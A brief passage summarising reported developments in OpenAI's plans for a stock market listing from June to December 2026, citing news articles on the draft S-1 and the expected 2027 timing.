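When OpenAI announced its confidential draft S-1 on 8 June, it had not decided when to list, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). In September, Altman told Fortune that the company would not rush, according to *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026). By 1 December, the expected date had moved to the first half of 2027, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). A web search in early December found no public prospectus.
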